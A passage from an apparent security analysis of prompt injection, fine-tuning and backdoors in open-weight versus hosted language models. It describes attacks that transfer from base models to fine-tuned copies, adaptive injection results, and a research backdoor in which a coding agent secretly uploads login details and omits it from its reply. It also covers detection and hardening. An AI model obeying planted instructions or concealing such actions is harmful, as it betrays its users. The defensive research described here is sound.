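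The chain can be short, however. Anysphere builds its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's weights. If it also runs the model for its customers, they all get a new version as soon as Anysphere installs it. Companies also partly choose how fast they deliver fixes. Among eight expensive phones from 2017 with the same kernel version, Google's and Sony's received fixes fastest, and Xiaomi's, Oppo's and LG's received them slowest.

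### How fast attackers move

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, put the average time attackers take to exploit a new software flaw at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's latest estimate, in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), is −7 days, meaning the average attack began a week before a patch existed.

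*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first known attack, down from 120 days in 2025. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.

These figures measure different things. Mandiant's is a mean, so flaws that attackers used long before a patch existed can pull it below zero. Garrity starts counting at publication and includes many flaws that attackers ignored for months. He also found that the share of exploited flaws attacked by their publication day fell from 29% to 23%. All three estimates leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. But each of the medians shows that attackers are getting faster.

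Defenders have become slower to patch. CyberScoop reports that organisations in Verizon's latest study took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. The older Windows data from Nappa and colleagues look even worse, with typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers patched when an attack on a flaw became available.

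Deployers of a model may get even less warning, since a published injection is already a working attack.

### How a new model reaches an agent

When the developer of a closed model replaces it with a new version, customers' agents that call the model by its general name use the new version the next time they run.

The developer of an open model updates it by publishing new files, often under a new name, as Z.ai did when it followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. Copies that people have already downloaded don't change, so each deployer has to hear about the new model, download it, test it and replace the old one. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* compares weights to software that users can copy, modify and build into systems "the releasing lab will never observe".

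Security researchers at SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys searched the internet for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open models on your own hardware. Over 293 days they found 175,108 that anyone could reach. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families by every counting method the researchers used, even though Alibaba and Google had already released newer generations of Qwen and Gemma. The average number of models per computer also rose from about three to four, which suggests that people add new models more readily than they delete old ones.

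These computers don't represent companies' agents well. Many were on home networks, and more than a third appeared in only one scan. A company that runs its models on properly protected servers wouldn't appear. But the scans show that old models can stay in use for a long time when nobody is responsible for replacing them.

Nearly half of these computers used the same compression format for their models, and SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how such models process text could affect a large share of them at once. Closed models have the same weakness, since every customer of a service may be using the same few models, but the service can replace them all.

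That power carries a risk, because a new version can break an agent that worked well with the old one. Suppose a travel company has spent months adjusting its assistant's instructions to one model. The new version writes dates in a different format, the booking tool rejects them, and customers can't change their flights. Dumitraș (2015), who also worked on the Windows study, describes the same conflict in software. Quick updates shorten exposure but can break other programs that depend on the old version.

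Providers of closed models often let customers pin their agents to a dated version. A pinned agent does not benefit from the new model's training against prompt injections, just as an old downloaded copy does not. But the provider knows which customers still use the old version and can warn them. It can also improve the filters around that version. Eventually the provider retires the version and its remaining customers have to move, whereas a downloaded model can be run indefinitely.

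How people receive updates may matter more than whether a product is open. Nappa and colleagues cite a study of Windows in which fewer than 5% of users were fully up to date before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default, and 90% were afterwards. In another study they cite, 97% of active Chrome users had a new version within 21 days, compared with 85% for Firefox (which is open source), 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera.

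A publisher or hosting company could in principle offer automatic updates for open models. Many deployers might refuse them because an update would change the model they had tested.

Even automatic updates miss some copies. The browser figures counted only browsers in use. Nappa and colleagues also counted installed copies that people rarely opened, and found that Chrome's fixes took 447 days to reach 95% of vulnerable computers. A forgotten agent can be more dangerous than a forgotten browser, which is mostly harmless until someone opens it, because the agent may still check a mailbox every morning and read whatever attackers send it.

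### Counting exposed days

A simple model shows how much slow updating could matter. Suppose a developer needs *D* days to produce a fix after attackers discover an injection, and half of the deployers who haven't yet updated do so every *h* days. On average, an agent is then exposed for

*D* + *h* / ln 2

days. The second term is the average wait before a deployer updates. It is longer than *h*, because a minority of deployers take far longer than the rest.

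If a fix takes 30 days to develop and a hosted service then updates all its customers at once, they are exposed for 30 days. If an open model's fix also takes 30 days, and half of the deployers still running the old version update in each 90-day period, the average exposure is about 160 days, made up of 30 days until the fix is released and an average of about 130 more until a deployer installs it.

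Each attack on the open model then works for about five times as long, so the model is equally secure only if usable attacks on it are about five times rarer.

Everything depends on how fast deployers update. The following table keeps the 30-day fix and varies the rest:

| How agents get the fix | Average days exposed | Compared with an immediate switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, everyone moves at once | 30 | 1 |
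| Hosted, 30% stay on the old version for another 180 days | 84 | 2.8 |
| Open, half of the remaining deployers update every 27 days | 69 | 2.3 |
| Open, every 43 days | 92 | 3.1 |
| Open, every 90 days | 160 | 5.3 |
| Open, every 200 days | 319 | 10.6 |
| Open, every 90 days, but a fifth keep the old model until two years after the discovery | 274 | 9.1 |

Three of the update rates come from software, though none of the original figures measures quite the same thing as *h*. In the Windows study, programs with silent updates took an average of 27 days to reach half of their users. Verizon's median is 43 days, and the median for Android is roughly 200 days. No comparable measurements exist for open-weight agents, so the 90 days is a guess.

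An open model with automatic updates does slightly better than a hosted model that lets many customers stay on an old version. Such version pinning can therefore cancel the advantage of central control, at least with these made-up numbers.

A well-run company can also have a much shorter exposure than the average open-weight deployer. DoorDash, for example, expected a delay of about six months only for models embedded in larger systems. If a tenth of its agents ran on such models, its average exposure would be 30 + 18 = 48 days. But this estimates how quickly DoorDash could switch, and a company unaware of a flaw has no reason to hurry.

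The model probably underestimates how long slow updaters stay vulnerable, because it assumes that deployers keep updating at a steady rate, while real patching often comes in bursts. Nappa and colleagues note that most owners of servers with a serious encryption flaw in 2002 patched within two weeks of either the announcement or the appearance of a worm that exploited it. Hardly anyone patched more than a month after either event. After a similar flaw in 2008, 30% of the affected servers were still vulnerable six months later.

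The relative difference in exposure between open and hosted models shrinks if the first fix is incomplete. Suppose the developer needs another 180 days to produce one that works. The hosted service's customers are exposed for 210 days and the open model's deployers for 340, which is 1.6 times as long. If prompt injection is as hard to fix as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects, this ratio may be more realistic than the fivefold difference.

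### Flaws in the serving software

Anyone who runs a model on their own servers also needs a program such as Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM to load the weights and answer requests. These programs are open source and have the same kinds of flaws as other software. An attacker who takes over the server can change the agent's instructions directly or replace the weights, without having to trick the model.

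In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu collected 50 security advisories for popular open-source AI software, up to June 2025. Of these, 29 were for flaws in the software that runs models, although the researchers had expected most to be in applications that deal with users. Of those 29 flaws, ten let an attacker crash or overload the program, and seven let an attacker run their own code.

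The median time from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of a fixed one was 398.5 days for this serving software, compared with 41 days for applications. Most of that time may have passed before anyone knew about the flaw, so the figure doesn't show that the maintainers were slow. The figure is also partly an assumption, because 14 of the 29 advisories didn't state which version introduced the flaw, and for those Gomez-Rangel and colleagues counted from the project's first release.

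A 2026 flaw in Ollama shows how a fix can exist without users knowing that they need it. An attacker could send the server a model file whose stated size was larger than its actual size. Ollama would read past the end of the file into other data in its memory, which the attacker could then retrieve. The attack took three requests and required no password. The fix, described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), checks the stated size against the actual size before reading.

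Ollama's developers released the fix on February 25. According to the technology site Borecraft, the release notes didn't mention that it fixed a security flaw, and the flaw received an official number only on April 28. Cyera, the company that found the flaw, published its advisory, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), on May 5. Anyone who noticed the change in the public code therefore had up to ten weeks to exploit the flaw before the advisory appeared, the kind of head start that Li and Paxson measured. The flaw's official record listed no known attacks as of May 4.

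The missing number matters because many companies rely on automatic alerts. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, warns dependent projects only about advisories its staff have reviewed, according to *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025). In September 2023, GitHub had reviewed 14,588 advisories, and another 197,609 were waiting. Ayala, Tung and Garcia found that late or missing numbers also keep projects from hearing about updates they need.

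Many Ollama servers run old versions. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 servers open to the internet in February, and roughly 1,000 of them still had a flaw from 2024 that lets an attacker take complete control. In an undated sample of 4,400 servers by the security company Malware Patrol, only about 7% ran the latest stable release.

Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers range from LeakIX's 12,269 to Cyera's 300,000, so the totals are unreliable. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The owners of exposed servers have changed that setting, often without adding a password, and are probably less careful than most companies. On 48% of the computers in SentinelLABS's scans, Ollama listed a model as able to call tools. Such a model may not be connected to a mailbox or a bank account, but if it is, a stranger could give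 the agent orders directly.

Automatic updates would help, but attackers can target those too. In April, researchers disclosed two flaws in the program that updates Ollama on Windows. The updater didn't properly check that an update came from Ollama's developers, so an attacker could use it to run their own code every time the user logged in. Borecraft found no published fix at the time.

Companies that use closed models don't have to maintain the serving software, because the provider runs and repairs it. They still need a program around the model, and attackers have begun to exploit flaws in such programs. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, including flaws in tools for building agents. In attacks on one of these tools, Langflow, intruders stole login details that were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Deployers of open-weight models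 can also avoid maintaining serving software by renting the model from a hosting company, which then has to install the fixes.

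## What fine-tuning does to an agent's security

A company that downloads an open model can change it as well as run it. Airbnb customises its Qwen models, and Anysphere made Composer 2 by training a Moonshot AI model further. Fine-tuning can make an agent better at its job but easier to misdirect, even if every training example is harmless. Researchers have also used it to make open models much harder to hijack.

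### Why harmless training can undo earlier training

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what the model learned earlier. Each training step makes the answers in the new examples more likely, and nothing protects behaviour that the examples don't cover. Suppose a travel company trains a model on thousands of conversations in which the assistant does what the customer asks. The assistant never refuses a request or ignores a suspicious instruction in these conversations, so the model may become less likely to do either.

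Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Later work found that harmless examples do more damage if the model represents them similarly to harmful ones, according to the review in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the experiment with a public set of everyday instructions and still found substantially more harmful answers from one Llama model and two Qwen models.

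The most detailed explanation comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, at first refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 everyday instructions, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. The same amount of training on school mathematics problems left the refusal intact.

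They then built a simple classifier for each original model that reads the model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last point before the model's answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. So the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this had less effect on what they did next.

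If resistance to injections fades in the same way, a fine-tuned agent might still distinguish a planted instruction from ordinary text but obey it anyway. That would make repairs easier, because a developer would only have to restore the correct response. But the experiment covered refusals, whereas an agent that meets an injection should ignore the planted instruction and continue its user's task.

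### Agents after training for their job

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on examples of agents doing ordinary web and coding tasks. They then tested both useful tasks and harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing. The results for web tasks, before and after training, were:

| Model | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
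|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Fine-tuning made every model more useful and more dangerous, but not always for the same reason. Llama refused much less often after training. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often, so they must have completed more harmful tasks mainly because they got better at finishing tasks. Injection attacks could also succeed more often for this reason, since an agent that used to fail partway through an attacker's instructions may complete them after training, even if it is no more likely to obey them.

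Hahm and colleagues also found this damage in two closed models. After fine-tuning on coding tasks, GPT-4o-mini carried out 42% of harmful coding tasks, up from 30%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out 78%, up from 50%.

In all these tests, the user made the harmful request. None measured how often an agent obeyed a stranger's email before and after training, which is what a deployer most needs to know. Two other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can also weaken resistance to attacks. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained models to detect hate speech and bias. The training improved their accuracy but often made them easier to fool with deliberately misleading inputs, although the effect was smaller in larger models. *MetaDefense* (2025) tested defences against harmful fine-tuning on a small Qwen model. When the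 attacker trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 20, attack success rates rose by 5 to 20 percentage points against five older defences but stayed at about 2% against the paper's own.

It therefore seems likely that ordinary fine-tuning weakens injection resistance in some models, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Fine-tuning can also add resistance that a model never had. The best-known open method is the one behind Meta-SecAlign, which Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe. The program around the model first puts all untrusted text into a separate type of message, so the model can learn to treat that type as data. The developers then build training examples like this:

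1. They take an ordinary request with some data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette".
2. They insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
3. The original model answers the recipe request without the insertion. This is the preferred answer.
4. The original model answers the yoga question on its own. This is the rejected answer.
5. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely when the model sees the request with the insertion.

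An earlier version of the method nearly always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request. Putting about half of the injections at the beginning raised task completion on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%.

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 14.7% to 1.9%. Task completion rose from 59.8% to 84.5%, but this improvement was specific to that model, and Chen and colleagues can't fully explain it. Nasr and colleagues showed that the defence is weak against attackers who adapt to it.

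The first of *SecPO*'s two changes is to train on strong attacks. For each of about 19,000 examples, one language model writes eight injections, a second scores how well they work on the model being trained, and the first tries to improve on them. After 240 attempts, *SecPO* trains the model on the most successful injection.

The second change is to the formula that training minimises. Write *P* for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and *P*₀ for the original model's probability. For an input *x* with an injection, Meta-SecAlign's method increases

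*m* = ln [*P*(preferred | *x*) / *P*₀(preferred | *x*)] − ln [*P*(rejected | *x*) / *P*₀(rejected | *x*)]

and pushes less hard as *m* grows. The problem is that the original model is easy to hijack, so it is a poor standard of comparison. Suppose it gave the rejected yoga answer a probability of 50%, and training has reduced this to 1%. The second logarithm is then about −3.9, which counts as a big improvement, and the pressure eases. SecPO instead calculates *P*₀ for the input without the injection. Nobody has mentioned yoga there, so the probability of the yoga answer might be one in a million. The second logarithm becomes about +9.2, and training keeps pushing hard until the model treats the planted question almost as if it weren't there.

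An agent often has to act on tool results, for example by entering a verification code that arrives by email. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found in *RAISED* that models trained with earlier defences sometimes stopped at such a step and asked the user for the code, although the user had told them to finish the job alone. The training had penalised models for following instructions in tool results without giving them much practice at using legitimate ones.

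With RAISED, the original model writes practice tasks, many of which require acting on a tool's guidance. It solves them and then, in a separate role, writes injections for the tool results. A copy of the model learns to match the next-token probabilities the original produces without an injection, whether or not the copy sees one. Because the targets always come from the original model, training puts little pressure on the copy to change in other ways. On ordinary questions, the copy's probabilities drifted about 30 times less than with Meta-SecAlign's type of training.

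These are the AgentDojo results before and after each kind of training:

| Training and model | Tasks completed | Fixed attacks succeeding | Adaptive attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign's method, Qwen3.6-27B (*SecPO*) | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.9% → 2.2% | 81.3% → 78.8% |
| SecPO, Qwen3.6-27B (*SecPO*) | 89.7% → 90.7% | 26.9% → 0.0% | 81.3% → 8.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign's method, Gemma-4-12B (Dhouib and colleagues) | 84.5% → 77.3% | 39.5% → 1.1% | Not tested |
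| RAISED, Gemma-4-12B (Dhouib and colleagues) | 84.5% → 83.5% | 39.5% → 1.0% | Not tested |
| RAISED, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B (Dhouib and colleagues) | 48.5% → 50.2% | 11.7% → 0.5% | Not tested |

RAISED's figures look excellent, but Meta-SecAlign's method also did very well against fixed attacks and then barely helped against an adaptive attacker that had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases. Nobody has yet run an adaptive attack on a RAISED model, so it is unknown whether RAISED would do better.

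In the SecPO test, the attacker succeeded in 9 of 80 cases against the closed GPT-5.5 and in 7 against the hardened Qwen model, a difference too small to rank them. Starting from the saved attacks, the hardening took seven hours on eight AI chips. This supports the view that many open models are easy to hijack because their developers haven't put in the effort to secure them, and that outsiders can partly make up for it. The researchers also released the training examples, so any developer can use them.

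SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack from $0.88 against the original Qwen model to $34.90 against the hardened one, although the second figure is based on only seven successes. The attacks that still worked usually presented the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the job. In one case, a user asked for a repair to a programming environment, and the attacker used a project's instructions file to claim that the tests required extra code with weak cryptography. The agent wrote that code and also finished the repair. In more than half of the 140 successful attacks in a larger benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to look for a problem.

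Resistance to attacks doesn't always carry over to new situations. *TRACER* (2026) tested six versions of a model in training, which had learned to resist attacks phrased as follow-up messages. When the researchers presented the same attacks as retrieved documents, the average attack success rate rose from 18% to 53%. SecPO's results are more encouraging, since the model resisted attacks in agent tasks and images even though its training examples contained neither.

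### When attackers have the hardened weights

*SecPO* assumes that attackers don't have the model's weights, although its developers published them. They did run two white-box attacks on a hardened Llama-3.1-8B to compare their new formula with the older one, using versions that had both trained on strong attacks. With the new formula, the success rate fell from 8.7% to 5.8% for the gradient attack GCG. It rose from 9.7% to 10.6% for the other attack, which uses the numbers that represent each token inside the model to disguise planted text as part of the conversation's structure.

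Neither attack did much damage, which is reassuring because the model had never trained on gradient attacks. But the new formula helped far less against these attacks than against black-box attacks, whose success rates on the same model fell to 30–42% of their previous level. A defence that looks much better in black-box tests may therefore be only slightly better against an attacker who has the weights.

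GCG is also an old attack. The gradient attack that Shilov and colleagues used hardly worked against their defence until an AI system revised the attack, and a similar effort might produce a stronger attack on SecPO. Anyone who publishes hardened weights should expect people to try this, and their attacks could succeed more often than the low white-box figures suggest.

The researchers reply that gradient attacks produce meaningless text that a simple filter can catch. Such a filter works on strings of random-looking tokens, but research on derivatives has shown that attackers can use a model's internals to find more natural wording.

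### Do private copies inherit public weaknesses?

A deployer can keep its hardened weights private. An attacker then has only the public model the deployer started from, and attacks prepared on that model might fail on the private copy. In the optimistic case for open weights, this is an advantage of customising a model.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with jailbreaks, fine-tuning eight public models on five ordinary tasks each. The attacker could study the public model but couldn't send any messages to the fine-tuned versions. Standard GCG attacks prepared on the public model worked on 9% to 40% of requests to its fine-tuned versions, depending on the model.

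Tan and colleagues' own attack did much better. The attacker makes several practice derivatives from the public model and records which jailbreaks still work on them. The attacker then trains a simple classifier to predict this from the public model's internal numbers, and uses it to search for wording that should survive fine-tuning. The attack's success rates were 63% to 89%, and for every model it beat running GCG directly on the derivative's own weights. A filter for unnatural text stopped none of the attacks on the four models where they tried it.

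Safety training during fine-tuning didn't help much either. Adding examples of harmful requests and proper refusals reduced the success rate from 70% to 67% for derivatives of Llama 2 and from 89% to 75% for derivatives of DeepSeek. Tan and colleagues propose secretly rearranging and rescaling the public model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. This reduced success rates on four models to between 18% and 31%. They acknowledge that an attacker with access to the protected model might be able to work out the rearrangement.

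These results are for jailbreaks of fairly small and now old models, so they may overstate the risk to an agent hardened against injections. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* has the closest evidence on injections. When the researchers tried GCG strings from Qwen3-4B on the much larger Qwen3-32B, reusable strings kept about three-quarters of their success rate, and strings tailored to a single task kept about 40%. But the larger model is only in the same family as Qwen3-4B, not derived from it. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-4B would be much closer to the original, so the strings would probably keep more of their success rate.

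Models can also share weaknesses because they were trained on the same data. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied prompts that make a model write endlessly and so run up costs. Prompts prepared on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers worked well on Qwen models trained on the same answers, but lost much of their effect on other Llama models. A deployer who fine-tunes a model on a popular public dataset may therefore give it weaknesses that attackers can find by studying someone else's model trained on the same data.

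Together, these experiments suggest that keeping a derivative's weights private protects it much less than private weights protect a closed model. Attackers who know the base model can prepare most of an attack on it. A company can try to keep the name of its base secret, but that can fail, as it did when a developer identified the base of Composer 2.

### Compressed copies

Many deployers compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. This changes every weight slightly and could in principle damage a defence. In the one direct test, *SecPO* compressed its hardened Qwen model to 8 bits per weight, half the original size. None of the fixed attacks in two benchmarks succeeded, the same as before compression.

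Fixed attacks on the unhardened model succeeded 26.9% of the time at full precision and 11.2% after compression. The compressed version ran on different serving software, which may explain part of the difference. A model that makes more mistakes can also fail at an attacker's task, so it would be unwise to treat compression as a defence.

Tan and colleagues found that compression had little effect on inherited weaknesses. Their attack's success rate on 8-bit and 4-bit copies stayed within six percentage points of the rate at full precision. Compression therefore seems less of a concern than fine-tuning, but these studies included no adaptive attacks on a compressed model that had been hardened against injections.

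### Who can harden a model, and who can damage it

A deployer with open weights can use any of these methods. It can train on injections that resemble its own customers' emails, and it can repeat the hardening after each round of training for new tasks. With Meta-SecAlign, it can also adjust the strength of the defence while the model is running, because the training produces a small set of extra weights that a single number scales up or down. The deployer can also control how the model starts its answers. When Hahm and colleagues made a fine-tuned Llama agent begin every response with "I can't", it carried out none of the harmful web tasks, but it completed fewer than half as many useful ones as it did without the prefix. Openings chosen by an automated search increased refusals with almost no loss of useful work.

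The freedom to fine-tune an open-weight model also lets a deployer weaken an agent's security without noticing. No one checks the training data or tests the fine-tuned model unless the deployer arranges it.

A customer of a closed model can fine-tune it only through the vendor's service, using the training methods the vendor offers. For example, Hahm and colleagues couldn't choose how GPT-4o-mini and Gemini started their answers, so they had to add text to the user's request instead. A customer couldn't use SecPO's formula unless the vendor built it into the service. But the vendor can inspect the training data and test the new model before the customer uses it.

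Inspecting the fine-tuning data doesn't solve the problem, though. The examples that weakened Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were ordinary coding tasks, so a filter would have found nothing to flag. Customers who want to remove a model's safeguards can also disguise their data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists fine-tuning services as a way for attackers to undo safety training without having the weights. A vendor would protect honest customers better by running the same injection tests on every fine-tuned model as on its own models.

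The biggest advantage of closed models may be that many customers never need to fine-tune them. A company that gets good enough results by writing better instructions keeps all the resistance to attacks the vendor trained into the model. The same is true of an open model, but a company that chose a small one to save money is more likely to need fine-tuning to make it useful.

If a company does fine-tune, the order of job training and hardening probably matters. The SecPO and RAISED results come from freshly hardened models, and later training for a particular job could weaken the defence. It is safer to train for the job first and harden the model afterwards, or to mix injected examples into the job training. SecPO and RAISED both use the model's own answers as targets, so they should work on a model that has already been trained for its job.

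### What to test after each fine-tune

The essential comparison is between the old and new versions of the same agent, with the same tools and the same attacks. Several of these experiments show what it should include:

- **Useful work.** *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign and found that no attacks succeeded. None succeeded against the undefended model either, because it could complete only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. The tests should also include tasks in which the agent has to act on what a tool tells it.
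- **Adaptive attacks.** The table above shows how misleading fixed ones can be. SecPO's developers published a program that makes up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases for less than $200.
- **Every route in.** An agent that reads emails, documents and web pages needs the same attack in each of them, as the *TRACER* result shows.
- **Attacks prepared on the base model.** These are what a well-informed attacker would try first.
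- **The exact version that will run,** including any compression.

A company that retrains its agent every month has to test it every month, even if it uses the same kind of data. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tune three times with different random choices, such as the order of the examples. Compliance with harmful requests typically differed by 5 percentage points between repeats, and by as much as 26. Retraining can also activate behaviour that someone planted in the base model, as *All-in-One* (2026) found with one of two harmless datasets.

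The number of tests matters too. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because an attack that works 3% of the time has a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A rise from 1% to 3% would triple the number of hijacked agents, and a test of this size could easily miss it.

It isn't clear how many deployers do any of this. Hahm and colleagues observe that research on fine-tuning agents rarely considers safety and that the training data usually contain no hostile situations, but they were describing research, not company practice. Companies also often lack a baseline. Z.ai published no hijacking results for GLM-5.2, so a company that fine-tunes that model must also test the original to tell whether its training made the model easier to hijack.

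## Hidden backdoors and tampered copies

A company can test its agent thoroughly and still miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to find out who could catch it. The model runs a command-line programming agent. Until the system date reaches 2026, the agent runs only the commands its user needs. After that, it also uploads the user's login details to an outside server, but its reply describes only the work the user asked for.

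The upload happened in at least 99.6% of conversations that contained the trigger, and in the main tests no reply mentioned it. The larger of the two poisoned models scored about the same as the original on average across 18 benchmarks, so comparing scores would not have revealed the tampering.

A backdoor like this hardly changes *r*, the number of usable attacks found per year, because it is only one attack. But *T*, the time an attack keeps working, could be as long as the model stays in use. The attacker may not have to send anything, because the trigger is a date.

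### Three ways in

Zingg and colleagues describe several people who could create a backdoor. A stranger can post poisoned text on public websites and wait for developers to collect it as training data. A dishonest developer, or one employee who evades the company's checks, can plant a backdoor during training. Someone else can alter a published model and pass the copy off as the original, for instance on a website that imitates the real download page.

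Open and closed models are both exposed to poisoned web pages and dishonest employees. Altered copies mainly threaten open models, because customers of a closed model never download the model. Compressed copies are a particular concern because, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out, third parties quickly repackage new models in compressed form, many local users run these versions, and whoever makes them could add a backdoor.

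A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in a file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners can look for such code, but they can't detect a behaviour that exists only in the weights.

### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. These documents taught a model to write gibberish after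 a trigger phrase.

A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, they made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

An agent that writes gibberish stops working, which is much less dangerous than obeying an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to plant a harmful action. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three small models, then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The trigger was either a rare string that an attacker plants in something the agent reads, or an ordinary type of file path already found on a targeted company's computers. The table shows the share of requests for which the agent responded, at least once in 32 tries, with a command to download and run the attacker's program.

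| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Counting success over 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is. With a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries, each try could succeed only about 8% of the time on average. But an agent that works all day gives the attacker many tries.

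The poison also amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, though that result comes from a single training run. Planting a harmful action in an agent therefore seems much harder than planting gibberish. However, success rose with model size in every configuration, and the best current models are far larger than the ones tested. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison also changes during training, so it would be risky to extrapolate from size alone.

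A deployer can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. But in the 4-billion-weight agent, the file-path backdoor worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

Publishing the training data only partly helps outsiders detect poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned text worked better when written as ordinary prose than as imitation conversations, so someone searching the data may find nothing conspicuous. Some developers publish their data as a list of web addresses. Zingg and colleagues note that the content at those addresses can change, so an outsider may inspect a different page from the one the model was trained on.

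### Searching with the weights

Microsoft built a scanner that uses a weakness of many backdoors, which is that the model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the behaviour. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally surround a conversation, which can make the model repeat pieces of its poisoned training data.
2. It picks out suspicious fragments from this text.
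3. It tries each fragment as a trigger and checks whether the model concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the output becomes unusually predictable.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed harmful response, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which differs each time.

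The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years on the same problem. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a test on language models in which two teams' detectors perfectly separated poisoned models from clean ones, but they still call large language models an unsolved security challenge. The backdoors in that test linked one fixed string to another, whereas a real attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is also unsolved.

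A simpler check is to make the model choose its words much more randomly than usual and watch for odd behaviour. When Pallakonda and colleagues did this without the trigger, their poisoned models attempted the upload in 2% to 4% of trials at the most random setting. A clean model trained on the same conversations never attempted it in 12,000 trials. But a deployer, unlike the researchers, wouldn't know which upload to look for.

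They also measured how far training had moved the weights from the original model. The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times as big in the poisoned models as in the clean ones. To make this comparison, a defender has to trust the publisher's description of the training recipe and train a clean model with it. A site that hosts models might manage that training, but most users couldn't.

### Searching without them

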